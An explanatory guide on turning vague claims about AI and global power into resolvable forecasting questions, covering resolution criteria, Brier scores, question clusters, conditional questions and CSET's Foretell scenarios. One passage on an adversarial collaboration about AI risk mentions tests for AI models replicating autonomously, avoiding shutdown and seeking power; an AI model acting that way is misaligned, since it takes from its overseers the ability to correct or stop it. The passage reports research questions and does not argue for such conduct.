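# How to turn vague claims about AI and global power into resolvable forecasting questions

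## Why claims about AI and global power are hard to test

A forecasting question is a question about the future with a closing date and a fixed way of deciding the answer. Intelligence agencies, research groups and public websites ask each member of a group for a probability, then compare the probabilities with what happened. This method works well for elections and bond prices, but badly for broad claims about how artificial intelligence (AI) shifts power between states, companies and armed groups, because the people who make such claims rarely say what would show the claims to be wrong.

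Three such claims were common in public debate in 2026. One is that AI is driving an arms race. On 1 December, a column by the Bloomberg writer Catherine Thorbecke (2026) ran under the headline "The AI arms race has a new front: safety". Three months earlier, Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, had accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI". ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) quotes his remark from the South China Morning Post.

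Another claim is that AI makes states dependent on others. Naomi Haefner's article "AI's biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency" (23 September 2026) complains that too many executives choose AI models without asking who ultimately controls them.

Another claim is that AI strengthens non-state actors. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told a conference of counter-terrorism chiefs on 29 June 2026 that AI, digital platforms and unmanned weapons had "supercharged" terrorists' "ability to recruit, finance and plan attacks", according to the automatic transcript on the UN website (United Nations, 2026).

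### The same events, read both ways

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Thorbecke, writing after the talks, saw safety as another area of competition in the AI race. Liu and Widder (2026) had discussed the upcoming meeting in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* and asked how real the race was. They recalled that people took both the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 and a language model from the Chinese startup DeepSeek in January 2025 as proof that the United States was falling behind.

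People can agree on the facts of the Shenzhen talks and still disagree about whether they confirm or refute the idea of an AI arms race. Those who believe in the race can argue that rivals tend to negotiate limits when the competition frightens them, while doubters can argue that governments bent on winning would not discuss guardrails at all. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* takes a position in between, arguing that Chinese developers are racing, but along other axes of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's policy.

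Claims about dependence are also hard to test, because the answer depends on how dependence is defined. Many governments now buy "sovereign AI", AI systems that run on their own soil and under their own law. Chang (2026), in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, reports that, according to researchers at Stanford, the products Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI sell under this label often repackage dependence on American technology. The buyer gains control over location and jurisdiction, but not over the underlying chips and software. A new national data centre is therefore a step towards independence if the test is whose courts have authority over it, but a step away if the test is who can cut off the supply.

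The choice of measure can even reverse the order in which two countries rank. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and count the positions each country holds. Companies headquartered in Switzerland account for nine positions and activity on Swiss territory for one, while Vietnam has one position through its firms and four through its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link alone gives a government control. The claim that middle-sized countries are dependent is also open to dispute, even if none of them can match the United States or China alone, because Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that they can preserve real choice by acting together.

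Right after his remark about armed groups, Guterres said that technology also offers powerful tools to detect threats early and stop the flow of illicit money. If arrests for terrorist plots doubled next year, the increase could mean that AI had produced more plotters or that it had helped the police find them.

### What people mean by a "fair chance"

People can also disagree without noticing because they read words for likelihood differently. In 1961 President Kennedy asked his Joint Chiefs of Staff whether a CIA plan to topple Fidel Castro would succeed, and they told him it had a "fair chance". The adviser who wrote those words reportedly had 25% in mind. Kennedy approved the plan, and the landing at the Bay of Pigs failed. Good Judgment Inc, a forecasting company, later asked financial advisers, political analysts, investors and journalists at a workshop what probability they took "fair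 chance" to mean. Their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

A workshop exercise is weak evidence by itself, and it measures how people interpret a phrase, which may differ from how often "fair chances" happen. But larger surveys have found similar results. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked 1,700 people about a "real possibility" and found that most put the probability somewhere between about 20% and 80%. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, says that "could" and "might" can mean anything from about 10% to about 85%. Two analysts who both write that AI "could" set off an arms race may think they agree while holding almost opposite beliefs.

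Vague timing also makes it easier for forecasters to avoid being proved wrong. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two defences people use when events go against them: the predicted thing almost happened, or it will happen eventually. The second defence is sometimes a good one. Tetlock tells of an expert who, in 1992, expected Russia and Ukraine to go to war by 1997 over Crimea and the eastern provinces, with oil and gas used as weapons. Something close to this happened in 2014. The forecast was wrong on its own terms, though few people who ignored the expert in 1992 would now say he had nothing to teach them. Most pundits give no date, so their forecasts can't be judged wrong in this way.

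### The parts of a forecasting question

A forecasting question takes away these exits by fixing the details before anyone knows the outcome. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, written for a public forecasting website, ask authors for the following:

- a title, which should match the detailed rules and give no false impression of them;
- background, which explains why the question matters;
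- resolution criteria, the written rules that say which facts count as which answer;
- a resolution source, the dataset, document or body whose word decides the answer, with a fall-back in case it disappears;
- an opening date, a closing date after which nobody can change a forecast, and a resolution date, when the answer should be available.

Resolution is the official decision on a question's answer. Metaculus strongly discourages changing a question's wording after it opens, because people have already made forecasts on the old version.

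The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public platform that is now closed but archived, used this format for questions about technology and security. One question, about publications in 2021, was *What percentage of U.S. AI publications will have a Chinese co-author* (2020). It opened on 22 October 2020, closed on 1 April 2021 and resolved on 3 January 2022, after 106 people had made 149 forecasts. For a question about China's chip imports, the platform named the United Nations' Comtrade trade database as the source. People who disagree about whether export controls are working can still accept the same Comtrade figure, even if they interpret it differently.

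### Base rates, crowd forecasts and the Brier score

Good forecasters usually start from the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. To forecast new American export controls, they might count the recent years in which Washington added any. The status quo was the more common outcome in Tetlock's tournaments. In the last year he described, it held about 70% of the time, so a forecaster who knew nothing else might have started at 30% for any question about change. For AI, the difficulty is choosing which past events to use as a comparison. One forecaster may choose the Cold War nuclear build-up and another the spread of the internet, and they will start from different numbers.

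A crowd forecast combines many people's forecasts into one probability. The simplest version is the average, which tends to be more accurate than most of the individual contributors. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock explained to Nathan Labenz that organisers can improve on the average by giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records.

To compare forecasts with events, tournaments commonly use the Brier score. For a yes/no question it is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

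Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 100% for something that doesn't happen scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes a question on whether the United States would impose new or expanded export controls on advanced AI chips, cloud access to AI computing or AI model weights in 2025. On 9 May 2025, one forecaster put the probability at 34%, while the crowd's forecast was 55%. By December, three weeks before the deadline, the crowd's forecast had dropped to 10%.

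| Forecast of "yes" | Score if the answer is no | Score if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster, May: 34% | 0.34² = 0.12 | 0.66² = 0.44 |
| Crowd, May: 55% | 0.55² = 0.30 | 0.45² = 0.20 |
| Crowd, December: 10% | 0.10² = 0.01 | 0.90² = 0.81 |

If the question resolves "no", the crowd's December forecast will score much better than the forecaster's May forecast, but the crowd had seven more months of news. Compared with the crowd's forecast from the same day in May, the forecaster's will score better. A fair comparison has to use forecasts made on the same date.

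The score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes the probability is *p* but reports *q* can expect a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. Exaggerating for effect therefore worsens a forecaster's score on average, whereas television commentators are rarely penalized for it.

A single forecasting question can settle what happened, but one score is still little evidence of whether a forecaster has good judgment or was lucky. If a person gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may have been sound, because three in ten such events should fail to happen. Judging the forecaster requires many questions, to check whether about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance occurred.

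### An argument that no outcome could settle

A dispute much like the present one about AI led Philip Tetlock to forecasting tournaments. In 1984, American experts were arguing about where the Soviet Union was heading. As Tetlock recalls in the *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, liberals feared that the Reagan administration was driving Moscow into retrenchment and perhaps towards nuclear war. Conservatives thought the Soviet system could be contained, but that it reproduced itself so reliably that it would never change.

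Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and began reforms that neither conservatives nor liberals had expected, and within a few years the Soviet Union was gone. Hardly anyone concluded that they had been wrong. Conservatives said American pressure had forced the change, and liberals said the Soviet economy was crumbling and the change would have happened anyway. Each account depends on a guess about what would have happened under a different American president, which we can't observe.

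This gap between explaining events and predicting them led Tetlock to start asking experts for probabilities in advance, beginning with specialists on the Soviet Union. By the time he published his book in 2005, he had gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. When they were 85% confident, the events happened roughly 65% to 70% of the time. His forecasting tournaments later grew, above all in the one the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015.

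### Rigour against relevance

In the second session of the Edge class, Tetlock (2015) says that scoring forecasts involves a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A rigorous question is one that a clairvoyant could answer yes or no without asking what the author meant. A relevant question bears on something policymakers care about, such as the stability of the eurozone or Vladimir Putin's intentions. Questions with more of one tend to have less of the other. A question about Spanish bond yields resolves cleanly, but the answer alone is weak evidence of whether the eurozone will last. Critics compare choosing questions for their rigour to a drunkard looking for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there, and Tetlock concedes the comparison.

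The RAND question on Chinese co-authors shows the problem for AI. It has a definite answer, and it was chosen because policymakers were watching how entangled American and Chinese research was. But if the share of joint papers fell, an arms race would be only one explanation, since stricter visas or companies publishing less could also explain it. At the other extreme, the Metaculus guidelines cite "Will the US decline as a world power?" as a question that everybody would like answered but that fails the clairvoyant's test. They suggest several narrower questions instead, such as whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050.

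The usual remedy is to replace a broad claim with several narrow questions that together bear on it, which Tetlock calls a question cluster. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend mixing questions that are certain to resolve but may not be relevant with questions that are clearly relevant but may not resolve clearly. How strongly a cluster can support or undermine the claim depends on how closely its questions relate to it, which remains a matter of judgment.

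Vague claims are still useful, because someone has to notice that AI might be shifting power before anyone can test whether it is. When Tetlock compared famous columnists unfavourably with anonymous forecasters who had a track record, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that columnists have a different job, finding out what the questions are. Tetlock largely agreed. He praised the columnist Thomas Friedman for asking, before the 2003 invasion, whether Iraq was the way it was because of Saddam Hussein or Saddam was the way he was because of Iraq. No tournament could have scored that question, but it was better than most that tournaments ask.

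Testing a claim starts with restating it so that it could turn out false. The next steps, in order, are choosing indicators for it, picking the questions whose answers would change minds, and writing their resolution criteria. The arms-race, dependence and non-state claims each serve as a worked example of these steps. The last steps are choosing forecasters, resolving the questions, and judging the original claim.

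## Restating the claim so that it could turn out false

In August 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote in *The AI power paradox* that AI "threatens the status of nation-states as the world's primary geopolitical actors". Put bluntly, AI will shift power from states to companies. Nobody can score that sentence as it stands, because it has no date and leaves open what would count as a shift. Anyone who wants to test it should first write down answers to four questions:

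1. Who gains and who loses? The answer may differ from state to state. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from computing power or models in a dispute over tax, but he has little doubt that in China the Communist Party is in command.
2. What do they gain or lose? Power could mean resources, the ability to refuse a government's demands, or the authority to make rules.
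3. Compared with whom or when, and by what date?
4. What part does AI play? It may be the cause of the change or merely what the parties are fighting over.

Segal compares about $3.3 billion of US government spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024, a ratio of roughly 33 to 1. The figures cover different years, and the first leaves out military research. Even an accurate ratio for one year couldn't show a shift, because that requires ratios from at least two dates.

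### Weak, middle and strong versions

The same sentence can make a modest claim or an enormous one, so it helps to write several versions and to name, for each, an observation that would count against it. For the claim about companies, they might be:

| Version | Restatement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Private companies will own a larger share of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2029 than in 2025. | The share stays level or falls. |
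| Middle | Companies will win a larger share of their public disputes with governments over the use of AI models in 2027–2029 than in 2024–2026. | They win the same share or a smaller one. |
| Strong | From 2031 to 2035, no government will manage to make any of the five largest AI companies withdraw a model it wants to keep selling. | One government manages it. |

The weak version rests on an existing trend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the private sector's share of AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. If the trend is likely to continue, a "yes" will change few minds. The strong version would be refuted by a single event, but it could also survive because no government tried, so a test should count attempts as well as successes.

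Writing the versions down in advance prevents a retreat from the strong one to the weak one. In 2021 Bremmer sketched three possible futures: technology companies displacing governments as the main digital sovereigns, states reasserting control, and state dominance giving way to an order led by companies. Three and a half years later, his *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* reported that the trends he had flagged had "only accelerated", but that the world was a "messy hybrid", dominated neither by technology companies nor by states. Both statements may be right, and he had offered scenarios rather than a single forecast, but a reader can't tell whether the original idea did well or badly. If he had attached dates and versions to it in 2021, the weak version would probably have passed and the strong one failed.

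### From a word to a score

Political scientists have long had this trouble with "democracy". *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) describes four levels between an idea and a number, and mistakes can enter at each one.

The top level is the background concept, the whole range of meanings that people attach to a word. For "power" this includes wealth, influence, the use of force and legal authority. The typical mistake at this level is to insist that the word "really" means one of these. Adcock and Collier recommend arguing instead that a particular meaning suits the purpose at hand, while staying within the range that other people recognise.

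The next level down is the systematized concept, the explicit definition that a researcher adopts, which usually takes more than one sentence. Adcock and Collier praise the sociologist Kenneth Bollen for dividing political democracy into political rights and political liberties, then distinguishing it from related ideas such as stability. Someone defining company power might likewise divide it into the ability to refuse government demands and the ability to set rules, and distinguish both from wealth.

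Once a term is defined, the next step is to choose an indicator, an observable quantity or event used as evidence for or against the broader claim. This step is called operationalization. An indicator can leave out something essential, as when several scholars defined democracy as including universal suffrage but measured only whether men could vote. It can also capture something outside the definition. One well-known index of democracy counted the votes won by parties other than the largest, and critics objected that this partly measured the party system.

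The weak version has both problems. The Epoch AI dataset behind the 40% and 80% figures covered only an estimated 10–20% of global capacity as of March 2025, and Epoch has since retired it. A newer dataset shows the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rising from 63% in early 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But that share could rise without governments losing any of theirs, if the five were outgrowing smaller companies.

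The bottom rung is the score, the value a particular case receives. Even with a good definition and a good indicator, the score can be wrong if someone codes the case badly. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, would be hard to code under the middle version. In February 2026 the US government designated the company a supply chain risk after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down in a dispute over the possible use of its products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. On 27 August a federal judge struck the blacklisting down (Weinger 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, that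 decision lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems.

A coder would record a win for Anthropic if they looked at whether the company kept its conditions, but a win for the state if they looked at whether the government could punish it. A coder working in early September might also have disagreed with one working in October. The remedy is to amend the definition. For example, a company might "win" only if, on a fixed date, it is keeping its terms and the government is still using its model. Adcock and Collier call such changes "friendly amendments" because they sharpen a definition without replacing it. Scholars of Latin America made one when they noticed that some freely elected governments had little authority over the military, and added to their definition of democracy that elected governments must have real power to rule.

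Adcock and Collier separate these repairs from disputes about the background concept. Before 2000, when its long-dominant party gave up the presidency, Mexico might have scored 5 out of 10 on an index of democracy. A critic might object that the score didn't fit the index's own definition of democracy, or that the definition itself was poor. Better data can settle only the first objection. Similarly, careful coding of the Anthropic case will not persuade people who think power has nothing to do with contract disputes.

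### The trouble with "AI-driven"

To call a shift of power "AI-driven" is to claim both that the shift will happen and that AI will cause it. A dataset or a court record can usually settle whether the shift happened, but AI's role is as hard to settle as whether American pressure brought about the Soviet reforms, because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. If companies win more disputes after 2027, the cause may be AI, but it may also be friendlier judges, a new administration, or governments' reliance on private satellites and cloud services.

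IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called FOCUS on judging how history would have differed if one actor had done something else on a given date. Its researchers could not re-run history, so they tested their methods by having hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. Forecasts about a simulation can be checked, but skill at making them may not carry over to forecasting relations between the US government and a technology company.

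One way round the problem is to drop the causal part of the claim and say so. The middle version in the table already does this, because it covers disputes about AI models without claiming why companies win them. A note beside the question should state that a "yes" does not show that AI caused the change. A "no" is then stronger evidence than a "yes". If companies win no more disputes than before, that counts against the claim that AI is shifting power to them, unless its defenders can show that companies would otherwise have won fewer. If companies do win more, the claim gains some support, but so does every other explanation for the increase.

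Another way is to ask a conditional question, which is scored only if a stated condition is met. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains the format with an example. Forecasters put the chance that the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion at 56% if Bing reached a 5% market share, and at 44% if it did not. The 12-point gap suggests how much forecasters thought Bing's success mattered. However, only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because only one of the two conditions can occur.

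In a conditional pair on Metaculus, eleven forecasters gave a US-China AI treaty a 1% chance if the US banned TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, or forced its sale, and a 5% chance if it did neither. The condition came true and there was no treaty, so the 1% forecast resolved "no", which would earn it an excellent Brier score of 0.0001. Metaculus annulled the 5% forecast, meaning that it cancelled the question without an answer and scored nobody on it. If there had been no ban or sale, Metaculus would have scored the 5% and annulled the 1%. Only the four-point gap between the forecasts bore on whether a ban would make a treaty less likely, and no outcome could have tested it. Hundreds of pairs would show whether people are good at conditional forecasts in general, but one forecast in each pair would still go unscored.

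Even two perfectly accurate conditional forecasts would not measure the effect of the condition. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, illustrates this with vitamin D. People with high levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, yet randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces the risk a little at most. People with high levels also tend to be richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. In politics, a condition can also be evidence of what leaders are thinking. If Donald Trump sent the US military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine, forecasters would raise the odds of nuclear war partly because the order is dangerous and partly because a president willing to give it might do other dangerous things. The treaty forecasts may have the same flaw, because a forced sale of TikTok might be a sign of hostility in Washington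 that would prevent a treaty anyway.

The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed using conditional markets to make decisions, replied that markets will converge on the estimate that wins bets, and that this is the right one for decisions. That may be true for someone choosing what to do, but someone who wants to know whether AI caused a change needs the causal estimate. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, provided that people treat them like observational statistics. Metaculus points out that conditional questions can also reveal that two people who agree about each event separately disagree about how the events are connected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* describes a different tool, in which researchers interview experts to find more informative questions.

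The remaining way is to compare AI with similar cases without it. Companies also fight governments over satellites, social media and telephone networks. A question could ask whether companies will win a larger share of disputes over AI models than of disputes over other digital services from 2027 to 2029. Both shares can be observed, so both sides of the comparison can be resolved. Bremmer's best example of a company acting like a state belongs in the comparison group, because it involved no AI model. Elon Musk refused to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. If companies were already winning such disputes without AI, AI may be adding little to their power.

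The weakness of this method is the choice of comparison. Governments may fight harder over AI because they fear it more, and profits from AI may strengthen the same companies in their other disputes. Adcock and Collier describe a similar problem in a five-country study of political participation. Party membership meant roughly the same thing in four of the countries but something different in the United States, so the researchers counted campaign work there instead. A list of disputes needs similar adjustment, with reasons given. For most claims about AI and power, the sensible default is to drop the causal part openly and add a comparison where a fair one exists. Conditional questions are better kept for learning how forecasters reason.

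### Who should approve the restatement

Bremmer and Suleyman could fairly object to every version in the table, because they wrote that AI threatens the standing of states, and a threat need not come true. If they object only after the questions have resolved, it will look like an excuse even if they are right. The person who made the claim should therefore see the restatement first, and so should somebody who doubts the claim, since either one alone may choose a version almost certain to resolve in their favour. If both agree on the wording, a panel won't have to grade the original essay once everyone knows what happened.

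People debating a claim need to agree on its definition and on what would count against it, but they can leave the technical rules until later. Similarly, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that when the definition of what an AI test measures exists only within the test itself, people without technical training find it hard to challenge. An explicit definition lets them join the argument.

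The Forecasting Research Institute tried something like this over eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 people who were sceptical that AI threatened humanity and 11 who were worried about it. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes how the participants proposed short-term questions, most of them due to resolve by 2030, whose answers would change their views about catastrophe by 2100. One of the strongest questions was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find dangerous abilities such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said that such a finding would worry them, and the worried group said that several years without one would reassure them.

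The two groups mostly differed, though, on which questions mattered most. The worried group cared most about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI systems observed seeking power in harmful ways. Two sides may therefore fail to agree on a single restatement, in which case each can write down, before the forecasts begin, what would count against its own view.

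Even a long discussion can leave gaps in understanding. The institute found that the groups could summarise each other's arguments well, but a reader commenting on the results noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's position left out its first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The organisers also admitted that their definition of an "AI takeover" might not match people's intuitions about good and bad futures. A simple safeguard is to ask both sides to judge a few invented outcomes before the questions open. For the middle version, one could be a company that keeps its terms but loses the contract. If the two sides disagree about who won, the definition needs to be amended again.

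If the author of a claim is unavailable or rejects every restatement, someone else who has defended the claim in print can stand in. The organisers should then publish the original sentence beside the restatement so that readers can see how much they differ. If nobody who believes the claim will accept any restatement, the questions may still be worth asking, but their answers shouldn't be used to judge the author's claim.

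## Choosing indicators and combining them

Once a claim has a definition and a deadline, it needs indicators. Most subjects offer dozens of candidates, and five questions help to sort them:

1. Does the indicator track the concept, or only something that often accompanies it?
2. Will it come out on time, from a body that will still exist when the forecasting question closes?
3. Does the publisher give notice before changing how it calculates the figures?
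4. Would someone with a stake in the answer find it hard to push the figure up or down?
5. Would it look different if the claim were false?

The value of goods traded between the United States and China is an obvious indicator of tension between the two governments. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compile the figure from customs documents, so the total would be hard to fake. They also announce changes. In *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, December 2020* (2021), they set out when they revise each kind of figure and gave a month's warning that they would stop publishing a combined total for OPEC, the group of oil exporters.

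Publication dates are less certain. The agencies published the 2020 total on 5 February 2021, but the 2025 total came out on 19 February 2026, in U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, December and Annual 2025* (2026). A lapse in federal funding had disrupted the schedule so much that the agencies listed the date of their next release as "To be determined". Even a question that relies on a government's main trade statistics should have a resolution date a few months after the data are due.

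The trade figure is an imperfect measure of tension because many other things affect it. Trade can shrink because of a recession as well as tariffs. In 2020 the agencies warned that they could not separate the pandemic's effects from everything else in the data, so a sharp fall that year would have looked much the same whether or not relations had soured. A question cluster helps by combining trade with indicators that have different weaknesses.

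### Foretell's three worlds

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried this in 2020 with a forecasting website called Foretell. The site's posts are now in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) describe the method as a simplified version of Tetlock's question clusters, which he meant to "collectively tip the scales of plausibility in high-stakes debates".

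Foretell worked from the top down, starting with a scenario, a picture of some part of the world three to seven years ahead, according to CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020). Researchers split each scenario into predictors, which are trends that would signal movement towards the scenario, such as rising tension between the United States and China. They then looked for metrics, Foretell's word for indicators that people could forecast over the next three to 18 months. Because no metric fully captures a predictor, each predictor was supposed to have several.

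Aiken and Page (2020), in *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today*, described the scenarios for 2025:

| World | US–China tension | US AI industry | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic & Securitized | High | Declining | The economy never recovers from the pandemic, trade with China nearly ends, and defence money replaces private funding for AI |
| Virtually Integrated | Low | Booming | Trade is free, and technology companies hire remote workers around the world |
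| Tense Economic-Security Balance | High | Booming | Security and commerce collide over trade and immigration, and the Pentagon and technology companies fall out |

CSET left out a scenario with low tension and a declining AI industry, which it considered unlikely. It then asked about 1,000 registered forecasters, most of them graduate students, to forecast the metrics.

### Trend departure

A forecast that trade will be $505 billion means little to someone who doesn't know what to expect. Foretell therefore compared each crowd forecast with a projection, a continuation of past data that a standard statistical method produces without any human judgment. It divided the gap between the two by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, the range in which the method expects the true value to fall. The result is the trend departure:

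trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) ÷ width of the confidence interval

The same sum works for events that have already happened, with the actual figure in place of the forecast. Trade between the United States and China in 2019 came in $109 billion below the projection, and the interval was $71 billion wide, so the departure was 109 ÷ 71 = 1.5. For 2021, the crowd forecast $505 billion, which was $142 billion below the projection, but the interval was now $156 billion wide. The departure was 142 ÷ 156 = 0.9. (Page and colleagues leave out the minus sign when a fall is what the predictor calls for.)

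The 2021 gap was larger in dollars than the 2019 gap but scored lower, because the 2019 drop had made the history more erratic and so widened the interval that the gap is divided by. Divided by the 2019 interval, the 2021 gap would have scored 2.0. Widening the interval after a shock is reasonable, but it means that the second of two equally large shocks in a row will score lower than the first.

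Trend departure also measures surprise and ignores the level. If military spending on AI had grown by the same large amount every year for a decade, a forecast of the same increase again would score about zero, even if rivalry was driving all of the growth. Someone testing a claim about an arms race should look at the level and the growth rate as well.

To get a score for rising tension, Page and colleagues averaged the departures of four metrics. They also showed what would happen if an analyst thought trade mattered most:

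| Metric | Trend departure | Equal weights | Other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less trade with China | 0.9 | 25% | 50% |
| Fewer O visas, for people of exceptional ability, going to Chinese nationals | 1.1 | 25% | 20% |
| More Americans with an unfavourable view of China | 0.5 | 25% | 20% |
| More Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace | 0 | 25% | 10% |
| Score for rising tension | | 0.6 | 0.8 |

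With equal weights the score is (0.9 + 1.1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.625. With the other weights it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.77. Any set of weights would have given a score between 0 and 1.1, so the crowd expected tension to rise faster than the trend, but how much faster depended on the weights the analyst chose.

The individual metrics can be more informative than their average. The airspace metric came from a question about how many sorties Japan's air force would fly against Chinese aircraft. That number depends on Japan's readiness to send up fighters as well as on what China does.

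Metrics can also overlap. Of the 18 questions linked from Aiken and Page's list for rising tension, nine concerned trade: two on trade levels, six on bans against particular companies and one on a trade truce. If each question counted equally, trade would make up half the score without anyone deciding that it should, and a single agreement between the two presidents could move most of that half.

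### Comparing the forecasts with what happened

The trade figures are now available. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Top Trading Partners* gives $657.4 billion for 2021.

| Year | Projection | Crowd forecast, October 2020 | Actual trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $622 billion | $491 billion | $560 billion |
| 2021 | $647 billion | $505 billion | $657 billion |

In 2020, trade was $62 billion below the projection and $69 billion above the crowd's forecast. In 2021, it was $10 billion above the projection and $152 billion above the crowd's forecast. The trend departure for 2021 was therefore about 0.1 toward more trade, whereas the crowd had expected a departure of 0.9 toward less.

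Whether the crowd or the projection did better in 2020 depends on which day's forecast is used. When CSET later scored 16 resolved questions, it used a crowd forecast of $510 billion and a projection of $635 billion, and the crowd was closer by $25 billion. With the October figures, the projection was closer by $7 billion. Anyone planning such a comparison should write down in advance which day's forecast will count.

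The cluster held up better than the trade metric. In CSET's results, the share of O-1 visas going to Chinese nationals fell 1.5 below its trend, twice as far as the crowd had expected, and unfavourable views of China were 0.6 above their trend. The 2020 trade figure was 0.5 below trend, and the three deviations average 0.9. Using the 2021 trade figure instead gives 0.7. These averages exclude the fourth metric, on Japanese airspace, which was not among the 16. The pandemic may have affected visas as well as trade, so even these results are not clean evidence of worsening relations.

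Of the three worlds, Tense Economic-Security Balance was the closest to actual events by 2025. US goods trade with China fell to $414.7 billion, 29% less than in 2024, in a year when Donald Trump imposed new tariffs on nearly all of America's trading partners, according to Black Belt News Network's *The US trade deficit in goods widened in 2025*. The AI industry was booming. American imports of computers rose by $101.4 billion in 2025, and the power capacity of AI data centres reached 29.6 gigawatts, roughly New York state's peak demand, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 closely resembles the one Aiken and Page imagined between the Pentagon and the technology industry.

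Parts of Domestic & Securitized came true as well. The same Stanford report finds that the flow of AI researchers and developers into the United States has fallen 89% since the 2010s. The consultancy BCG (2026) reports that the United States and China are each building AI technology to reduce their dependence on the other. But trade did not come close to ending, and the American AI industry did not decline.

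Trade did eventually fall below $491 billion, but "it will happen eventually" is not a valid defence of the crowd's forecast on a question about 2020 or 2021.

Foretell's scores pointed narrowly to the right world. In October 2020, Page and colleagues found the two high-tension worlds close and correctly ranked Virtually Integrated behind both. They saw a slight lean towards Tense Economic-Security Balance because the crowd expected commercial investment in AI to exceed its trend by 0.2. CSET's later analysis treats anything below 0.3 as no departure from trend, although CSET acknowledges that it chose this threshold arbitrarily.

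The results didn't support the lean either. Job postings requiring machine-learning skills came in 0.2 below trend, the revenue of the big technology companies 0.1 below and private technology funding 0.3 below, which pointed slightly towards Domestic & Securitized. All these questions had closed before ChatGPT, which set off the boom, was released in November 2022. Foretell's metrics reached 18 months ahead at most, so they could show that tension was rising but not what the AI industry would look like in 2025. A random guess among the three worlds would have been right a third of the time, so one near-success is weak evidence for the method.

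The record of military spending on AI is less clear, because CSET published two versions of its analysis. In the version on the forecasting website, the Defense Department's AI contracts finished 0.4 above projection. In CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results*, spending on both contracts and grants finished below projection. Neither version explains the difference. Readers could reach opposite conclusions about whether defence investment had risen, so it matters whether a publisher announces its revisions.

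### How one number can swamp the rest

Page and colleagues averaged metrics into predictors but chose not to average predictors into a score for each world. They argued that, with so few metrics, a second round of averaging would magnify errors in selection and weighting without adding insight, and their numbers support this.

The crowd expected tension to depart from its trend by 0.6, defence investment in AI by 0.2, commercial investment in AI by 0.2 and skilled migration by −0.3. For remote work, which had only one metric, the share of software-engineering job postings that allowed it, the departure was 5.2. Suppose an analyst had gone on to score each world anyway, counting a predictor as positive if it moved towards that world and negative if it moved away:

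| World | Average | Average without remote work | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic & Securitized | −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Virtually Integrated | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Tense Economic-Security Balance | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

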